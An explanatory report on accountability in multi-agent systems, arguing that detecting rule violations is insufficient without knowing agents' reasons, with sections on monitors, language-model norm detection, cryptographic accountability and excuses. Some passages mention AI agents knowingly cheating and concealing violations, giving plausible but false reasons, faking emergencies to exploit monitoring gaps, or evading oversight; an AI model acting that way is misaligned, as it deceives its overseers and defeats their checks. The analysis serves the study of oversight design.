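# Accountability in multi-agent systems: why detecting violations is not enough without a record of reasons

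## Norms, agents and what it means to be held to account

In a multi-agent system, several agents, software or human, act and affect one another. Such systems usually have shared rules, and some person, body or program checks whether the agents follow them. Accountability concerns who must answer for a breach, to whom, and with what consequences.

*Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes two cases in which a driverless taxi exceeds a 50 km/h speed limit. In the first, the taxi speeds to reach its destination sooner, and a fine is due. In the second, the passenger is in a medical emergency, and the traffic authority is expected to void the fine because the car had good cause. A roadside camera may report the same speed in both cases, which is why Slavkovik and colleagues hold that detecting violations is not enough for accountability.

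*Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) points out that much current talk of "AI agents" lacks an agreed definition. Here an agent is any person or program that pursues goals and chooses among actions to reach them. Examples include the taxi's driving software, its passenger, and a program that uses a large language model (a system trained on text to produce text) to plan a task and operate other software. Slavkovik and colleagues assume that agents are autonomous, intelligent and rational, but assume no knowledge of how they work inside. An institution without that knowledge cannot infer an agent's reasons from its design and has to get them some other way.

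A norm is a rule that specifies what an agent must, may or must not do in given circumstances. Before the institution can find a violation, it has to settle whether the facts meet the norm's conditions, such as whether the taxi was inside the zone, and, if two norms conflict, which one prevails. Conduct contrary to a norm that applies is a violation, whether or not the agent meant it. Disobedience is an intentional violation. A taxi that exceeds the speed limit because its outdated map shows a limit of 70 violates the norm without disobeying it.

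The institution is whoever or whatever maintains the norms, monitors conduct and decides on responses. It may be a traffic authority with human staff or a program, such as an automated moderator that bans people from a social media platform for breaking its rules.

Norms also differ from requests. According to *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (2026), norms rest on values or reasons, and a designated mechanism monitors and sanctions violations, whereas a user need not justify a request and has few sanctions to apply. For example, a speed limit is a norm, while a passenger asking a taxi to hurry is making a request. The distinction is less clear when a norm requires the agent to carry out requests. Slavkovik and colleagues give the example of a household robot that is under a norm to obey its owner but goes off to recharge its battery when the owner, who has already had two beers,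 asks for another.

### Why leave a rule breakable?

An agent can break a norm. The alternative is regimentation, in which the designer builds the system so that the forbidden act is impossible. For example, a taxi can break a 50 km/h speed limit that is enforced by fines. Fitting the taxi with a limiter that cuts its power at 50 km/h would regiment its speed.

*Whistleblowing and the machine* (2026), which discusses whether artificial agents should report wrongdoing, acknowledges that regimented systems are clearer and more precise than normative ones. If the limiter works, nobody has to monitor the taxi's speed or argue about a fine.

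Slavkovik and colleagues argue that designers can write constraints for every desirable and undesirable situation only in small, controlled environments. In larger ones, situations arise that the designers did not foresee, such as when a speed limiter holds a taxi at 50 even though the passenger is sick. They also worry that operators will be tempted to replace norms with constraints when an activity moves online, because constraining people is easier there than on a street. Taking away people's ability to break a rule can infringe their basic rights and make society less safe. It also deprives the institution of information, because disobedience can be a sign that a norm no longer serves its purpose.

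The argument from rights applies only partly to software. A person plausibly has a right to be able to break a rule and answer for it afterwards, but it is hard to see why a taxi would. For software agents, the case for norms therefore rests mostly on the incompleteness of rules, and that argument weakens as the task narrows. A payment program that must never send money to an unverified account is perhaps better regimented, so that it cannot make such a payment at all. A designer can regiment a few acts and leave the rest to norms.

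When an agent is still able to break a rule, the institution relies on calling it to account. Chopra and Singh (2014), in *The Thing Itself Speaks*, see no conflict between this ability and accountability. A party can violate any expectation for which it is accountable, and the other party may then demand an answer.

### The relation between account-giver and account-taker

Accountability is far older than computing. In ancient Athens, elected officials had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) recounts this example in its survey of what other disciplines can teach the builders of software agents.

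*Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007), an article on European government, defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, and much later work follows this definition. The actor is obliged to explain and justify what it did. The forum can question the actor and judge its answers, and the actor may face consequences as a result. In this report, the actor is the account-giver and the forum is the account-taker. A company that issues a press release about its taxis has not given an account in this sense, because the release addresses nobody in particular and the company was not obliged to issue it.

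Scholars dispute the last element, consequences. Bovens holds that being held to account differs from merely supplying information because a sanction is possible, even if it is never imposed. He then loosens "sanctions" to "consequences" so as not to exclude ombudsmen, who in many countries secure redress without any formal power to punish. Chopra and Singh treat accountability as independent of any sanctioning process. In their account, it requires that one party have the standing to expect something of another and to complain when it does not happen. The difference is slight for the speeding taxi, since the traffic authority has that standing and can also impose a fine.

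An accountability relation always covers a limited domain. Cranefield and Oren take this point from Emanuel and Emanuel's work on health care, which defines the domain as the activity, practice or issue on which others can legitimately call a party to justify itself. They also find it in Lindberg's work on political accountability, where the domain corresponds to the power the account-taker has handed over. The taxi's operator answers to the traffic authority for speed and may answer to a consumer body for fares, but the traffic authority cannot legitimately ask about fares. One account-giver can therefore face several account-takers with different criteria, which Bovens calls the problem of many eyes.

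Schillemans (2013), in *The Public Accountability Review*, divides the process into three phases:

1. In the information phase the account-giver reports on its conduct. For the taxi this would mean its speed, the time and place, and what it knew about the passenger.
2. In the debating phase the account-taker assesses the report, asks for more and hears the account-giver's defence. The authority might ask why the taxi did not call an ambulance.
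3. In the judgment phase the account-taker reaches a conclusion and decides whether and how to use the sanctions available to it.

Cranefield and Oren note that a software agent which expects questions has to decide beforehand what information to keep, and that the account-taker has to decide when to ask. They credit Baldoni and colleagues with a practical way to implement the information phase, by treating an account as a sequence of events. That suits systems whose agents share a view of the task. But agents from different organisations may differ in what they know, what they plan and which norms they recognise, and Cranefield and Oren think these agents need an open-ended exchange rather than a single report.

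### Neighbouring terms

People often confuse accountability with related ideas such as responsibility. Responsibility can mean a duty to carry out a task or a causal link to an outcome, and neither requires anyone to ask for an account. In an example that Cranefield and Oren borrow from the political scientist Melvin Dubnick, a bus passenger does not take the empty seat between two strangers, who meet as a result and later marry. The passenger is in a sense responsible for the marriage, but nobody will hold the passenger to account for it.

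Liability means that a rule attaches consequences to conduct. If the law makes the taxi's owner pay a fixed penalty each time a camera records the car above the speed limit, the owner is liable even if no one asks why the car was speeding.

Computing research has sometimes used "accountability" to mean traceability, the ability to tell who did what. Chopra and Singh object that traceability is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. When a nurse leaks a patient's records, the patient may hold the hospital to account rather than the nurse, so tracing the leak does not identify who owes an answer. A customer may likewise hold a network provider to account for an outage that an outside attacker caused. *Adaptive Accountability in Networked MAS* (Alqithami, 2025) continues the older usage. It presents a framework that records the provenance of interactions in cryptographically verifiable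 form, detects shifts in the agents' behaviour, attributes responsibility through a graph of causal influence, and intervenes, for instance by changing the agents' rewards. The framework may well help an institution find the source of a problem and correct it, but it does not include asking an agent for its reasons.

Control is a broader concept than accountability. The speed limiter controls the taxi completely, but the taxi does not have to account for its actions. Bovens would likewise consider a direct order or a financial incentive a form of control but not of accountability.

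Transparency is distinct from accountability, though people commonly expect it to produce accountability. A taxi operator that posts all its speed logs on a website is transparent, but no particular body has to read them and the operator need not reply to anyone who does. Fox (2007), in *The uncertain relationship between transparency and accountability*, questions the expectation, arguing that publicity works through shame and that the shameless may not mind exposure.

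Fox distinguishes three capacities that an institution may have, which Cranefield and Oren set out as a progression. The capacity to publish information produces, on its own, what Fox calls opaque transparency, in which the operator releases the logs it already holds. Adding the capacity to demand explanations brings out new information, such as why a taxi was speeding on a given night. Fox calls this clear transparency, and it is also a soft form of accountability. Hard accountability also requires the capacity to impose sanctions or compensate those harmed. A log of an agent's actions, however complete, provides only opaque transparency until someone has the right to question the agent or its operator about it.

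### What accountability is for

Bovens finds three purposes of accountability in the literature on government. The first is to let citizens and their representatives monitor and control those who act on their behalf. The second is to prevent concentrations of power by giving courts, auditors and similar bodies the right to demand answers. The third is to make public bodies learn, since officials who are regularly questioned have to face their failures, and others in similar positions see what works.

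Control is the aspect of accountability that transfers most easily to software. Cranefield and Oren reason that an agent that weighs costs and benefits will put more effort into goals for which it is accountable, and that it can also point out mitigating circumstances when it fails.

An invented earthquake relief mission illustrates how accountability can lead to learning. A supply robot takes a detour, meets an obstacle missing from its map and delivers hours late, and the condition of wounded people worsens. The human operator asks why it did not request a new mapping flight. The robot replies that its norm allowed such a request only if the map was at least a day old, and its map was two hours old. The operator lowers the threshold to one hour. The robot had broken no norm on this point, and the questioning exposed a fault in the norm. It is less certain whether institutions generally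 use accountability this way. Schillemans concedes that he and Bovens had overstated the place of learning in the literature. His later review found very few papers on it, including some that he and Bovens had written.

Cranefield and Oren think the remaining purpose, preventing concentrations of power, probably matters less for software than for human society. An earlier version of the argument, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents* by Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, includes the condition "assuming that our agents are not power-seeking". This is a strong assumption, and even if it holds, preventing concentrations of power still matters when the software is the institution. A program that monitors and sanctions people has power over them, and someone ought to be able to question its decisions.

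### A disputed word

Accountability has no generally agreed definition. Cranefield and Oren cite a review by Kaba that found 113 distinct conceptualisations of it in 217 articles, all on non-governmental organisations. Schillemans found more agreement. Of 210 papers from six disciplines, 53 per cent gave a formal definition, and roughly three quarters of those definitions shared a common core, in which an account-giver answers, after the fact, to a party with a legitimate claim to ask. The two results are compatible, since definitions can share a core and differ in what they add to it. But Schillemans took part of that core from Bovens, his frequent co-author, so the agreement he found is not wholly independent of the definition he favours.

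Some of the confusion comes from two senses of "accountability", which Bovens, Goodin and Schillemans (2014) separate in *The Oxford Handbook of Public Accountability*. As a virtue, accountability is a quality for which people praise an official or a firm, close to fairness or a sense of responsibility. As a mechanism, it is an arrangement under which one party can call another to account. This report uses only the second sense and follows Bovens in requiring that the party called to account can face consequences. An agent may therefore behave badly and still be accountable, but it is not accountable if nobody can question it, however well it behaves.

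Researchers disagree about whether a program can be accountable. Chopra and Singh argue that only people and organisations can owe an account, and that it makes little sense to call meeting-scheduling software accountable for the meeting. Cranefield and Oren want software agents that give and demand accounts. The disagreement is narrower than it looks, because a program can produce the account and answer questions while a person or company bears the consequences. Slavkovik and colleagues treat the agent itself as accountable to the institution, but in one of their examples, when a household robot ignores its owner, the sanction is a complaint to the manufacturer and a claim for reimbursement.

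## What detecting a violation shows, and what it leaves out

An institution can demand an account of a breach only if it knows about the breach. *Monitoring Norms*, a survey of work from psychology and organisational behaviour to multi-agent systems, therefore treats monitoring as the foundation of accountability, enforcement and sanctioning. Monitoring determines whether an agent's conduct broke a norm that applied to it. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that the institution must also know why the agent broke the norm before it can respond properly.

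### From an event to a verdict

Slavkovik and colleagues divide detection into two functions. Detach takes the norms and the facts of the situation, such as the place, the agent's role or an emergency, and returns the norms that apply once any conflicts between them are resolved. Breach takes those norms and the agent's conduct and returns the norms that the conduct violates. Suppose a camera records a taxi at 72 km/h. If the street is in a 50 km/h zone, Detach returns the 50 km/h limit, and Breach returns it too because the taxi exceeded it. If Breach returns nothing, the taxi has complied and the case ends there.

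This assumes that the institution knows what the agent did. *Monitoring Norm Violations in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bulling, Dastani and Knobbout, 2013) analyses the case where it knows only part of what happened. The paper describes a system by its possible runs, which are infinite sequences of states. A norm is the set of acceptable runs, and any run outside the set violates it. A monitor is a function m that maps each run r to m(r), the set of runs consistent with what the monitor observed. An ideal monitor returns only r, while a monitor that observes nothing returns every possible run.

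The monitor detects a violation if every run in m(r) violates the norm, and compliance if every run in m(r) satisfies it. If m(r) contains both kinds of run, the verdict is "indifference". A monitor is sound if every violation it detects is real, complete if it detects every violation, and sufficient if it is both. For example, suppose a monitor observes only the first step of a run, and the norm forbids a certain state at every step. If the first step leads into the forbidden state, the monitor correctly detects a violation. If it does not, the run may still violate the norm later, so the verdict is indifference. The monitor is therefore sound but incomplete.

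A monitor can also be sufficient for one norm and useless for another. A roadside device may measure a car's speed without showing whether the driver is wearing a seatbelt. Bulling and colleagues propose combining monitors by keeping only the runs consistent with all of their outputs. If a norm requires exactly one of two facts to hold, a monitor for either fact alone cannot show whether the norm was violated, but the two together can.

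Custard (Chopra and Singh, 2016) is a language for specifying which events create a norm, bring it into force, and fulfil or violate it. A compiler turns the specification into queries that compute verdicts from databases and event logs. In the main example, a patient keeps health records with an online provider and can allow others, such as a health coach, to read them. The provider commits to authorising the coach within a day of the patient's permission, unless the patient withdraws it. A second norm prohibits the coach from forwarding the records. An entry in the forwarding table therefore establishes a violation, which is permanent because no later event can change the fact that the forwarding occurred. Custard can also count violations. In the example, the provider must declare a coach "out of compliance" after more than two such violations in a year.

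Each norm in Custard specifies who holds the expectation and who must meet it, so the institution can determine who may demand an account from whom. But the example's forwarding table has no column for the reason data was forwarded. If one coach sends a patient's blood-sugar readings to a paramedic and another sells them to an insurer, the two entries differ in the recipient but count equally towards the limit of two.

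### Language models as monitors

Formal monitors need someone to encode the norms and events first, whereas language models can accept both in ordinary language. *Norm Violation Detection in Multi-Agent Systems using Large Language Models* (He, Ranathunga and colleagues, 2024) reports an early test of this, using 80 generated stories about a family of four. Each story was a list of 6 to 30 events, such as entering a room or moving a tomato to a crate. The household had ten norms, including keeping most fruit and vegetables in the refrigerator and not disturbing the father in his study. Three of nine human judges assessed each story, and their majority verdict served as the standard. ChatGPT-4 matched it 86 per cent of the time, Mixtral 81 per cent and Llama 2 58 per cent.

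ChatGPT-4 missed 51 per cent of the violations that the human raters had found, and raised false alarms in 4 per cent of the other cases. Combined with its overall score of 86 per cent, these rates imply that only about a fifth of the judgments concerned violations, so a program that always answered "no violation" would have scored roughly 79 per cent. Some of the missed violations were probably abstentions. The models could also answer "cannot be determined", which corresponds to the verdict of indifference, and ChatGPT-4 often did. The raters never chose that answer, so He and colleagues counted it as "no violation".

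Newer results are much better, though on easier material. *Social Norm Reasoning in Multimodal Language Models* (Chowdhury, Debnath and Savarimuthu, 2026) tested five models on 30 stories of about 100 words each, and on the same stories as four-panel comic strips. The stories covered five familiar norms, including knocking before entering and not littering. The models averaged 95.33 per cent on text and 83.58 per cent on images, and the best of them, GPT-4o, reached 98.75 and 92.5 per cent. They had most trouble with stories in which a bystander punishes other people for failing to punish a violator. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and the leading models of late 2026 would probably do better. Detecting violations in short, clear stories no longer seems to be the main difficulty.

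Neither test covers motive. The eight questions that Chowdhury and colleagues put to the models concern which norm applies, to whom, whether someone kept or broke it, and how others reacted. They also asked each model for its reasoning, but only about its own verdict. If Emily, the mother in their stories, puts a tomato in a crate, nothing in the story indicates whether she forgot the norm or found the refrigerator broken, so a model could score 100 per cent without identifying her reason.

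### Two taxis, one trace

Suppose two speeding taxis pass the same camera at 72 km/h. One driver is merely in a hurry, and the other has a passenger in a medical emergency. The camera produces the same record for both, but most people would want the authority to fine only the driver in a hurry.

Spelled out, the argument of Slavkovik and colleagues has three premises and a conclusion.

1. Some violations are right, because no set of rules foresees every case.
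2. The proper response to a violation depends on why the agent broke the norm.
3. Different reasons can leave the same observable trace.
4. Therefore detection alone cannot settle the response.

The conclusion follows because, in the terms of Bulling and colleagues, the camera returns the same set of possible runs for both taxis. Any procedure that works only from the camera's output must therefore treat the taxis alike, and if they deserve different treatment, it gets one of them wrong. This can happen even when the camera is both sound and complete for the speed limit.

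The conclusion needs only the second and third premises. The claim that some violations are right also supports the view that responses should vary, but the argument holds without it. Even if no violation were ever right, a taxi with an outdated map would need a new map, while a taxi that covers its number plate before speeding would need a different response.

Some violations may be right. *Reasoning about Norms Revision* (Dell'Anna, Dastani and Dalpiaz, 2018) gives the example of a 10 km road with a speed limit of 15 km/h and a fine of 10,000 euros. The designer's objective is that no car should spend more than 35 minutes on the road, but a car that obeys the limit needs at least 40, so every obedient driver defeats the objective. Like Slavkovik and colleagues, Dell'Anna and colleagues hold that designers often cannot foresee such cases.

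Such examples don't show how common justified violations are, which matters more than the argument suggests. If one speeding taxi in a thousand carries a sick passenger, an authority that fines them all makes one mistake per thousand fines. It may reasonably decide that hearing a thousand explanations is too much work to avoid one mistake. The argument shows that a procedure based on detection alone will sometimes err, but not whether avoiding those errors is worth the effort.

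A subtler objection to the premise that responses depend on reasons is that they might depend on circumstances instead. Suppose a third taxi speeds to save time, without detecting that its passenger is having a heart attack. Its circumstances match those of the emergency taxi, but its reason is the same as the hurrying taxi's. If only circumstances count, the authority should let it off. But a fine is meant to influence later conduct, and the same software will presumably speed again tomorrow with a healthy passenger. The reason therefore seems a better guide for deterrence and blame. It matters far less for compensation, because a pedestrian whose leg the taxi breaks has the same injury whatever the taxi was trying to do.

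Whether different reasons leave the same trace depends on the monitor. A roadside camera records the same thing whatever the taxi's reason for its speed, but an investigator with the taxi's microphone recordings, its route requests and the internal data it used to choose its speed may be able to tell the reasons apart. An institution can therefore collect enough information that the third premise no longer holds, but that information would be, more or less, a record of reasons.

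### Ways to manage without reasons

The simplest alternative is to write the exceptions into the rule. If the limit were "50 km/h unless a passenger is in a medical emergency", the emergency taxi would break no norm. Custard supports this with an "except" operator, and Slavkovik and colleagues themselves include emergency status among the facts that determine which norms apply. Dell'Anna and colleagues would let a system revise its norms as it runs, for instance by confining the 15 km/h limit to times of heavy traffic. The component they propose uses records of violations, their contexts and the system's objectives, so it could identify a limit as too strict without asking drivers for their reasons.

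A written exception works well when the case recurs, has clear boundaries and depends on something the monitor can check, such as whether the vehicle is a registered ambulance. The camera cannot detect a passenger's emergency, so the authority has to get evidence from the taxi or the passenger, which amounts to asking for reasons. With a vaguer exception such as "unless there is good cause", the authority has to make the same inquiry earlier, to decide whether the norm applied. Slavkovik and colleagues prefer to leave the norm unchanged and decide about exceptions separately, so that the breach stays on record even when the authority forgives it.

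Under strict liability, the authority instead fines every speeding taxi without considering the operator's reasons. This is cheap to administer and gives operators no incentive to invent emergencies. An operator whose taxi saved a life can pay the fine and consider it money well spent. Strict liability seems right for small fixed penalties, especially where the payment compensates a victim, but the case for it weakens as the consequences grow. If operators lost their licence after a third offence, a firm that often carries patients could lose its business for conduct that the authority would approve of. The authority would also learn little from its fines, because they look the same whether the limit is badly chosen, the maps are old or the operator is careless.

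A third option is regimentation, which makes violations impossible, so the question of motive never comes up. Even Custard shows the limits of this approach. Chopra and Singh assume that access controls enforce authorisations, and by convention nobody can violate one. They keep prohibitions for acts that a designer cannot easily block, and they consider it generally impossible to build a system that cannot leak confidential information. People can also want an explanation when an act is blocked. If a passenger dies in a taxi that could not exceed 50 km/h, no norm was broken, but the family will want to know why someone fitted the limiter. Regimentation is best for acts that no circumstances could justify and that a designer can actually prevent.

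A more promising approach is to infer the motive from context. The authority could combine monitors, adding a second source of evidence such as whether the taxi drove to a hospital. The two taxis would then leave different traces. Such evidence may well be more reliable than the taxi's own report, and an authority with enough of it would not need to question the taxi. So the objection is right that the agent need not state its reasons. But the authority still needs to know them, since inferring a motive is a way of finding out the reason. The inference can also fail, because a taxi rushing a visitor to the hospital before visiting hours end leaves much the same trace as one rushing a patient there.

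The last objection is that today's AI systems lack the judgement to be trusted with exceptions, so they should follow the rules, and refuse the task or ask a person if a rule seems wrong. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, January 2026), which Anthropic uses to train its Claude models, lends this some support. It says that when aims conflict, Claude should generally put safety ahead of ethics, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values. Safety here means not undermining appropriate human oversight during the present phase of AI development. But the constitution also replaced a list of standalone principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways, while keeping firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. It therefore supports the objection more clearly when an exception would mean evading oversight than when the rule is something like a speed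 limit.

Refusal is a sensible default when there is time to consult someone, but a poor one for a taxi already on the road with a sick passenger, where pulling over to await instructions may be the worst choice available. Agents will also break rules they ought to follow. When one does, the developer has to know whether it misread the rule or understood it and broke it anyway, because a clearer instruction may fix the first fault but probably not the second. A policy of strict compliance would make waivers rare, but developers would still need to know the reasons for a breach.

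### Accountability as proof of fault

Much of computer security uses "accountability" more narrowly, to mean only detecting a fault and proving who committed it. *PeerReview* (Haeberlen, Kouznetsov and Druschel, 2007) describes such a system for networks whose machines, or nodes, belong to owners who may not trust one another. Each node signs its messages and keeps a log of what it sends and receives, in a form that reveals later tampering. Any other node can request the log and replay it through a reference implementation, a correct copy of the software. If the replay and the log disagree, the log proves that the node deviated. It is harder to prove that a node has ignored a message, because the network may have delayed its reply, so the other nodes only mark it as suspected until it responds.

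PeerReview guarantees that if a node breaks the protocol in a way that affects a correct node, the fault is eventually detected. It also guarantees that a correct node can always defend itself against a false accusation, but the only valid defence is that the node followed the protocol.

Cryptographers have developed the same idea for tasks such as voting. *Accountability* (Kuesters, Truderung and Vogt, 2010) proposes a general definition and proves that verifiability, roughly the ability to check that a result is correct, is a restricted form of accountability. The paper applies its definitions to protocols for contract signing, voting and auctions, and repairs one that it found unusable in practice. *AUC* (Graf, Küsters and Rausch, 2022) describes accountability as a way to obtain undeniable cryptographic proof of misbehaviour, which gives parties an incentive to be honest. The protocol-analysis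 tool Tamarin Prover implements a related definition, in which parties are accountable for violations of a stated security property. Under that definition, a party controlled by an attacker is dishonest even if it does nothing wrong, so dishonesty alone does not make it responsible for a violation.

This kind of accountability is enough when no reason could make a deviation acceptable and the response is the same in every case. Haeberlen and colleagues note that a node can go wrong because its hardware or software fails, an attacker takes it over, or its operator tampers with it. The other nodes need to isolate it in each case and can do so without determining the cause, but a customer deciding whether to sue the operator needs to know what the cause was.

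The method also depends on a complete specification of correct behaviour, as Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge in discussing the letter and the spirit of the law. If a shared storage system lets users declare how much space they contribute, and zero is a valid amount, PeerReview cannot expose a freeloader who declares zero. It also cannot easily check what a node reports about the outside world, as when a faulty weather station reports a light breeze as a gale. A taxi under a rule with a medical exception could exploit the same gap by reporting a false emergency, and replay would not detect the violation. PeerReview further assumes that correct nodes are deterministic, so the same inputs always produce the same outputs. Agents built on language models are often not deterministic, and a task like planning a journey sensibly has no reference implementation to replay.

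*Adaptive Accountability in Networked Multi-Agent Systems* (Alqithami, 2025) tests its framework for tracing responsibility and adjusting agents' rewards in simulations. In these, learning agents draw on a shared resource and are penalised for hoarding it. The framework flags alliances when it detects unusual communication or sudden jumps in consumption. The abstract reports simulations with up to 100 agents, and success against harmful collusion or hoarding in over 90 per cent of configurations, but the reported experiments cover only 10 and 50 agents. They also compare only different settings of the framework, with no run without it, so they cannot show how much it helps. Forced redistribution lowered inequality in all four settings with 50 agents but raised it in three of the four with 10.

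The agents' reasons matter little if the aim is only to keep a resource evenly distributed, but they would matter if some agents had good reason to take more. An agent that stores power for a hospital before a forecast storm would produce the same jump in consumption as a hoarder, and Alqithami's framework could therefore cut the agent's reward.

Counts of violations by commercial AI agents also leave out the reasons for them. Suppose a tester runs two agents through the same tasks and finds that the first breaks the rules in 1 per cent of its runs and the second in 60 per cent. That difference would help anyone choosing between them, but it doesn't show whether an agent misread its instructions, took a shortcut it believed was allowed, or knowingly cheated and tried to hide it. If one ambiguous instruction caused most of the second agent's violations, rewording it might prevent most of them.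 The first agent would still call for an investigation, despite its lower rate, if its violations were deliberate and concealed.

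## Explanations, justifications and excuses

An institution that asks why an agent broke a norm can get three kinds of answer, each leading to a different verdict on the same act. Suppose a driverless car crosses a solid line and drives for two seconds on the wrong side of the road, and the traffic authority asks its operator why. The operator may reply that the route planner detected that the other lane was empty and used it to pass a slow van. This is an explanation, which states how the act came about without defending it, so the fine stands.

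If the operator replies that a child had run into the road and the car could not have stopped in time, it is offering a justification, a reason why crossing the line was right or permissible in the circumstances. The car still crossed the line, but no sanction is due. If the operator replies instead that snow hid the line from the car's cameras, it is offering an excuse. It concedes that the car should have stayed in its lane but argues that it does not deserve full blame. The authority might then reduce the fine and ask why the car was driving in such snow.

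Slavkovik and colleagues define an excuse more narrowly, as an argument that obeying the norm was out of the agent's control. They use "explanation" for the argument of a protester, who breaks a rule by choice and wants the institution to change it. In ordinary use the word is broader, and most justifications and excuses contain an explanation. The reply about the child, for instance, both explains and defends the crossing. *Justificatory and Explanatory Argumentation for Committing Agents* (Letia and Groza, 2013) presents a logic for software agents that separates justifying an agent's commitments from explaining why its situation made it act as it did.

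### Where the distinction comes from

In *A Plea for Excuses* (1956), the philosopher J. L. Austin distinguishes two ways of responding to an accusation of having done something bad or untoward. In a justification, the accused accepts responsibility but denies that the act was bad, arguing that it was a good, sensible or permissible thing to do, at least on that occasion. In an excuse, the accused admits that the act was bad but doesn't accept full responsibility, or any. They might object that simply saying "X did A" leaves out that somebody nudged X, or that A was partly an accident.

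Austin gives the example of someone who has dropped a tea-tray. "An emotional storm was about to break out" is a justification, and "there was a wasp" is an excuse. He thought justifications and excuses were distinct in principle but saw that some pleas could be read as either. A man who pleads provocation may mean that rage took over and he was not truly acting of his own accord, or that the injury entitled him to retaliate. The same ambiguity arises when a trading program breaks a contract after its partner has fed it false prices, since the false prices may have corrupted its calculations or released it from the deal.

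Austin also warned that few excuses clear anyone completely. The average one takes us "out of the fire into the frying pan", as when someone who has broken a dish pleads clumsiness and is blamed for that instead of malice. He valued excuses for what they reveal about action, since each points to a breakdown at a particular stage. The stages he lists are receiving intelligence, appreciating the situation, invoking principles, planning and controlling execution, and they closely resemble the stages of a driverless car's software. A car with snow on its lens fails to receive intelligence, while one that mistakes a plastic bag for a child fails to appreciate the situation, and a developer would repair the two faults differently.

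Scott and Lyman (1968), in *Accounts*, brought the same two terms, excuse and justification, into sociology. They define accounts as statements that explain untoward behaviour and bridge the gap between actions and expectations. In a passage that Poulson (2017) quotes, they add that people use accounts when an action is "subject to a valuative inquiry", which fits the authority's question about the solid line well enough. Shugyokai's *sociology accounts*, a set of notes on the article, lists scapegoating and appeals to accident among the excuses, and appeals to loyalty and denials that anyone suffered injury among the justifications.

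Scott and Lyman considered both the content of an account and how listeners receive it. They call excuses and justifications "socially approved vocabularies", and say that honouring an account restores equilibrium. But a listener can honour a false account, or reject a true one that sounds strange. A program trained on human writing could plausibly learn the approved vocabulary, so it might give an acceptable reason that is not the one it acted on.

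Philosophers still disagree about what makes something an excuse. Van Loon (2023), in *The Grounds of Excuses*, presents several definitions, including one on which an agent with an excuse acted wrongly but deserves no blame, or less than full blame. Sliwa (2019), in *The Power of Excuses*, asks what unites the "motley bunch" of considerations people appeal to, including tiredness, a looming deadline, a wailing infant, duress and ignorance.

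Offering an excuse can also be a way of claiming responsibility. *excuses and responsibility* (2008) reports a talk in which the legal philosopher John Gardner contrasted excuses with pleas of insanity. A defendant who offers an excuse still claims to be someone who responds to reasons, a claim that a defendant who pleads insanity gives up. A similar distinction may apply to software, whatever its moral standing. A car that strayed because of snow can keep driving under the ordinary norms, but if its controller has failed altogether, the authority should take it off the road instead of weighing its excuses.

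### The reason that existed and the reason acted on

The psychologist Bertram Malle, whose work Slavkovik and colleagues draw on, found that people explain intentional behaviour by citing the agent's reasons and unintentional behaviour by citing causes. For example, "It crossed the line to pass the van" is a reason explanation, and "It crossed the line because it skidded on ice" is a cause explanation.

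Software always has a cause explanation in principle, because some chain of computation led to every output. But an engineer could trace the car's steering command back through millions of numerical operations and still not give the authority the information it wanted. If the car crossed the line on purpose, the authority needs to know what the car was trying to achieve and how it interpreted the situation.

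A reason explanation has to cite a reason the agent actually had, which may not be the reason that best defends the act. Suppose the car crosses the line only to pass the van, and a moment later a ladder slides off the van's roof into the lane the car has just left. The car would have hit the ladder if it had stayed in that lane. It had not detected that the ladder was loose, but the operator later finds the footage and submits it as a justification.

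There was an excellent reason to cross the line, but Slavkovik and colleagues would not accept it as a justification, because they require a justification to be grounded in some aspect of the decision-making process that led to the act. A fine still makes sense, even though one could argue that the authority should not fine a car for doing what turned out best, because the software will cross the line again behind a van with no ladder. The same reasoning applies to the taxi that speeds without detecting its passenger's heart attack. Accepting such pleas is also dangerous in practice, because a driverless car records a great deal, and an operator free to search the recordings after every violation will often find something that would have been a good reason.

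### How good a justification has to be

Even a reason the agent did act on may convince some people and not others. The moral philosopher Bernard Gert sorted violations by whether impartial and reasonable people would publicly allow them. In Slavkovik and colleagues' summary, a violation is strongly justifiable if all such people would allow it, weakly justifiable if only some would, and unjustifiable if none would. They count it as strongly justifiable for the taxi to speed for a medical emergency, or for a robot guide dog to disobey the command "forward" because it has detected a car running a red light. It is unjustifiable for the taxi to speed only to save time.

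A weakly justifiable case might be a taxi that speeds because its passenger has a broken wrist. Some people would accept a little extra danger to shorten the passenger's pain, and others would not, even if they agreed on every fact.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Common Morality*, a review of one of Gert's books, describes how he would decide whether a violation is justified. The first step is to describe the violation's morally relevant features by answering ten questions. The second is to estimate and compare what would follow if everyone knew that this kind of violation was allowed and what would follow if everyone knew that it was not. The test therefore concerns the effects of publicly allowing a kind of act rather than of a single trip. If everyone knew that taxis may speed for a passenger with a broken wrist, passengers who were late for a train would falsely claim to have one.

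Gert devised the test for people, who may hope that nobody will copy the exceptions they make for themselves. It also suits software rather well, because a developer who programs an exception into one taxi has usually programmed it into the whole fleet.

### Five kinds of excuse

Boella, Broersen and colleagues (2009) drew on philosophy and jurisprudence to classify the excuses that agents in a multi-agent system might offer. Their five classes, with an invented example of each, are as follows:

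- Epistemic excuses concern what the agent knew. A purchasing program orders from a supplier that the company banned an hour earlier, because the new list has not reached it.
- Power-based excuses concern what the agent was able to do. A backup program misses its nightly deadline because the network is down.
- Norm-based excuses appeal to a conflict between norms. A records program ignores a customer's request for deletion because a court order requires the company to keep the file.
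- Counts-as excuses concern interpretation. A scheduling program may not message staff "outside working hours", takes this to mean the hours at head office, and wakes an employee on another continent.
- Social-based excuses appeal to common practice. A delivery robot blocks the pavement because every other company's robots do.

Some of these are only sometimes excuses. If the court order does outrank the customer's request, the records program did the right thing and has a justification. Gert treats breaking one norm to uphold another as a central case of justified violation. The program needs an excuse only if it ranked the two norms wrongly for an understandable reason. If "working hours" did mean the hours at head office, the scheduling program broke no norm. The appeal to common practice is a weak defence, since the other robots are blocking the pavement too, but the city may learn from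 it that nobody enforces the rule or that the robots have nowhere else to stop.

Boella and colleagues judge an excuse by whether it preserves the other agents' trust, and suggest that norm-based excuses do this better than counts-as excuses. That is plausible, because an agent that broke one norm to follow another evidently takes norms seriously, whereas one that relied on a convenient reading may do so again. An agent can still lose trust without being blamed. Nobody would blame the backup program for the dead network, but its users may well look for another way to store their files.

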